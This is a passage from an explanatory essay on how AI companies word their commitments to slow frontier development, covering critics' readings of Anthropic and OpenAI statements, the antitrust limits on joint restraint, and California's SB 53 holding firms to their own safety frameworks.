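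In November, Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models' capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this hopelessly inadequate and compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. On his assumption that six more generations would take Anthropic to a critical level, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. The actual delay could be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models during them. Häggström could calculate the 84-day total only because Anthropic gave a figure, which a phrase like "slower than it otherwise could be" does not provide.

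Critics had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of making earlier statements deliberately vague, so that the public would hear caution and investors would hear speed. Defenders replied that building the option to pause differs from wanting to pause now, and that someone can consistently be both excited and worried about AI. The statements were consistent with both explanations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its leader called for a slower one. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would benefit the company in front most, even if the call for it was sincere.

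A company's statements about its own limits are more informative. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on a change of mind among Anthropic's leaders, which no rival can observe or predict, even though it sounds absolute. A company that only wanted to keep its options open could still say which test results would change its mind and who would decide.

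Costly actions also help to separate the two explanations. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety work could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed training. OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. These steps probably all cost money, although a company might also delay a share sale because of the market. A rival can't tell from any of them how long the restraint will last.

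### Why rivals avoid exact deals

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a deal to delay better products could violate that ban.

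A plaintiff first has to show that there was an agreement. The US Supreme Court held in 2007 that a complaint must include facts suggesting that rivals agreed to behave alike, not just that they did. An exact text with dates and limits, signed by all the companies, would prove an agreement. General statements in separate essays and posts do not, so lawyers have good reason to prefer them. However, vagueness didn't prevent this suit and may only make it easier to defend against.

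A safety rationale does not automatically protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could argue that a shared testing standard improves their products without restricting competition, but that argument is weaker for an agreement to limit how fast they develop AI.

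A regulator may see "we will if they will" wording as an invitation to collude. In 2006 the FTC settled with Valassis, an advertising company whose chief executive had told investors on a public call the terms on which it would end a price war with its main rival. A promise to delay an AI model if competitors do the same has a similar form, though its purpose is very different. A promise that doesn't mention rivals, like Anthropic's 14 days, is safer legally, but it gives other companies no assurance that their own restraint will lead anyone else to hold back.

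The size of the legal risk is disputed. Amodei asked for government help because some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging", while Altman said OpenAI needed no exemption to begin safety work. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objected to a few powerful companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If these experts are right, antitrust law explains why companies avoid an exact joint limit on progress but does little to justify vague promises about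 testing.

### Laws that enforce a company's own words

A second legal pressure comes from laws that hold companies to their own frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the company chooses the thresholds. A company that fails to follow its framework risks the same fine as a company that never publishes one.

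Holding companies to their own safety commitments seems to reward vague wording. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. A company that had promised only "regular" tests would have had nothing to report. Anthropic's new policy extended the interval to six months, which it said would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Under SB 53, missing such a deadline could be a violation.

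The fine alone gives companies little reason to be vague. The duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the $1 million maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity and investor lawsuits would probably worry a company more. SB 53 also limits vagueness by listing topics that every framework must cover and requiring companies to publish and justify material changes within 30 days, but it does not set a minimum level of detail for the thresholds.

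Companies have responded partly by keeping their legal promises separate from their more ambitious ones. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for its duties under SB 53 and European rules. Its older Preparedness Framework still covers practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. It says it wants its main policy to focus on the gravest risks, and that statutes define catastrophic risk differently. These explanations are reasonable, but the separation may also make the ambitious promises harder for a regulator to enforce.

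An early dispute over SB 53 was about the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as "High" in hacking ability. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any such model. OpenAI denied a violation. In its defence, it said that its own wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only if a model could also act on its own over long periods.
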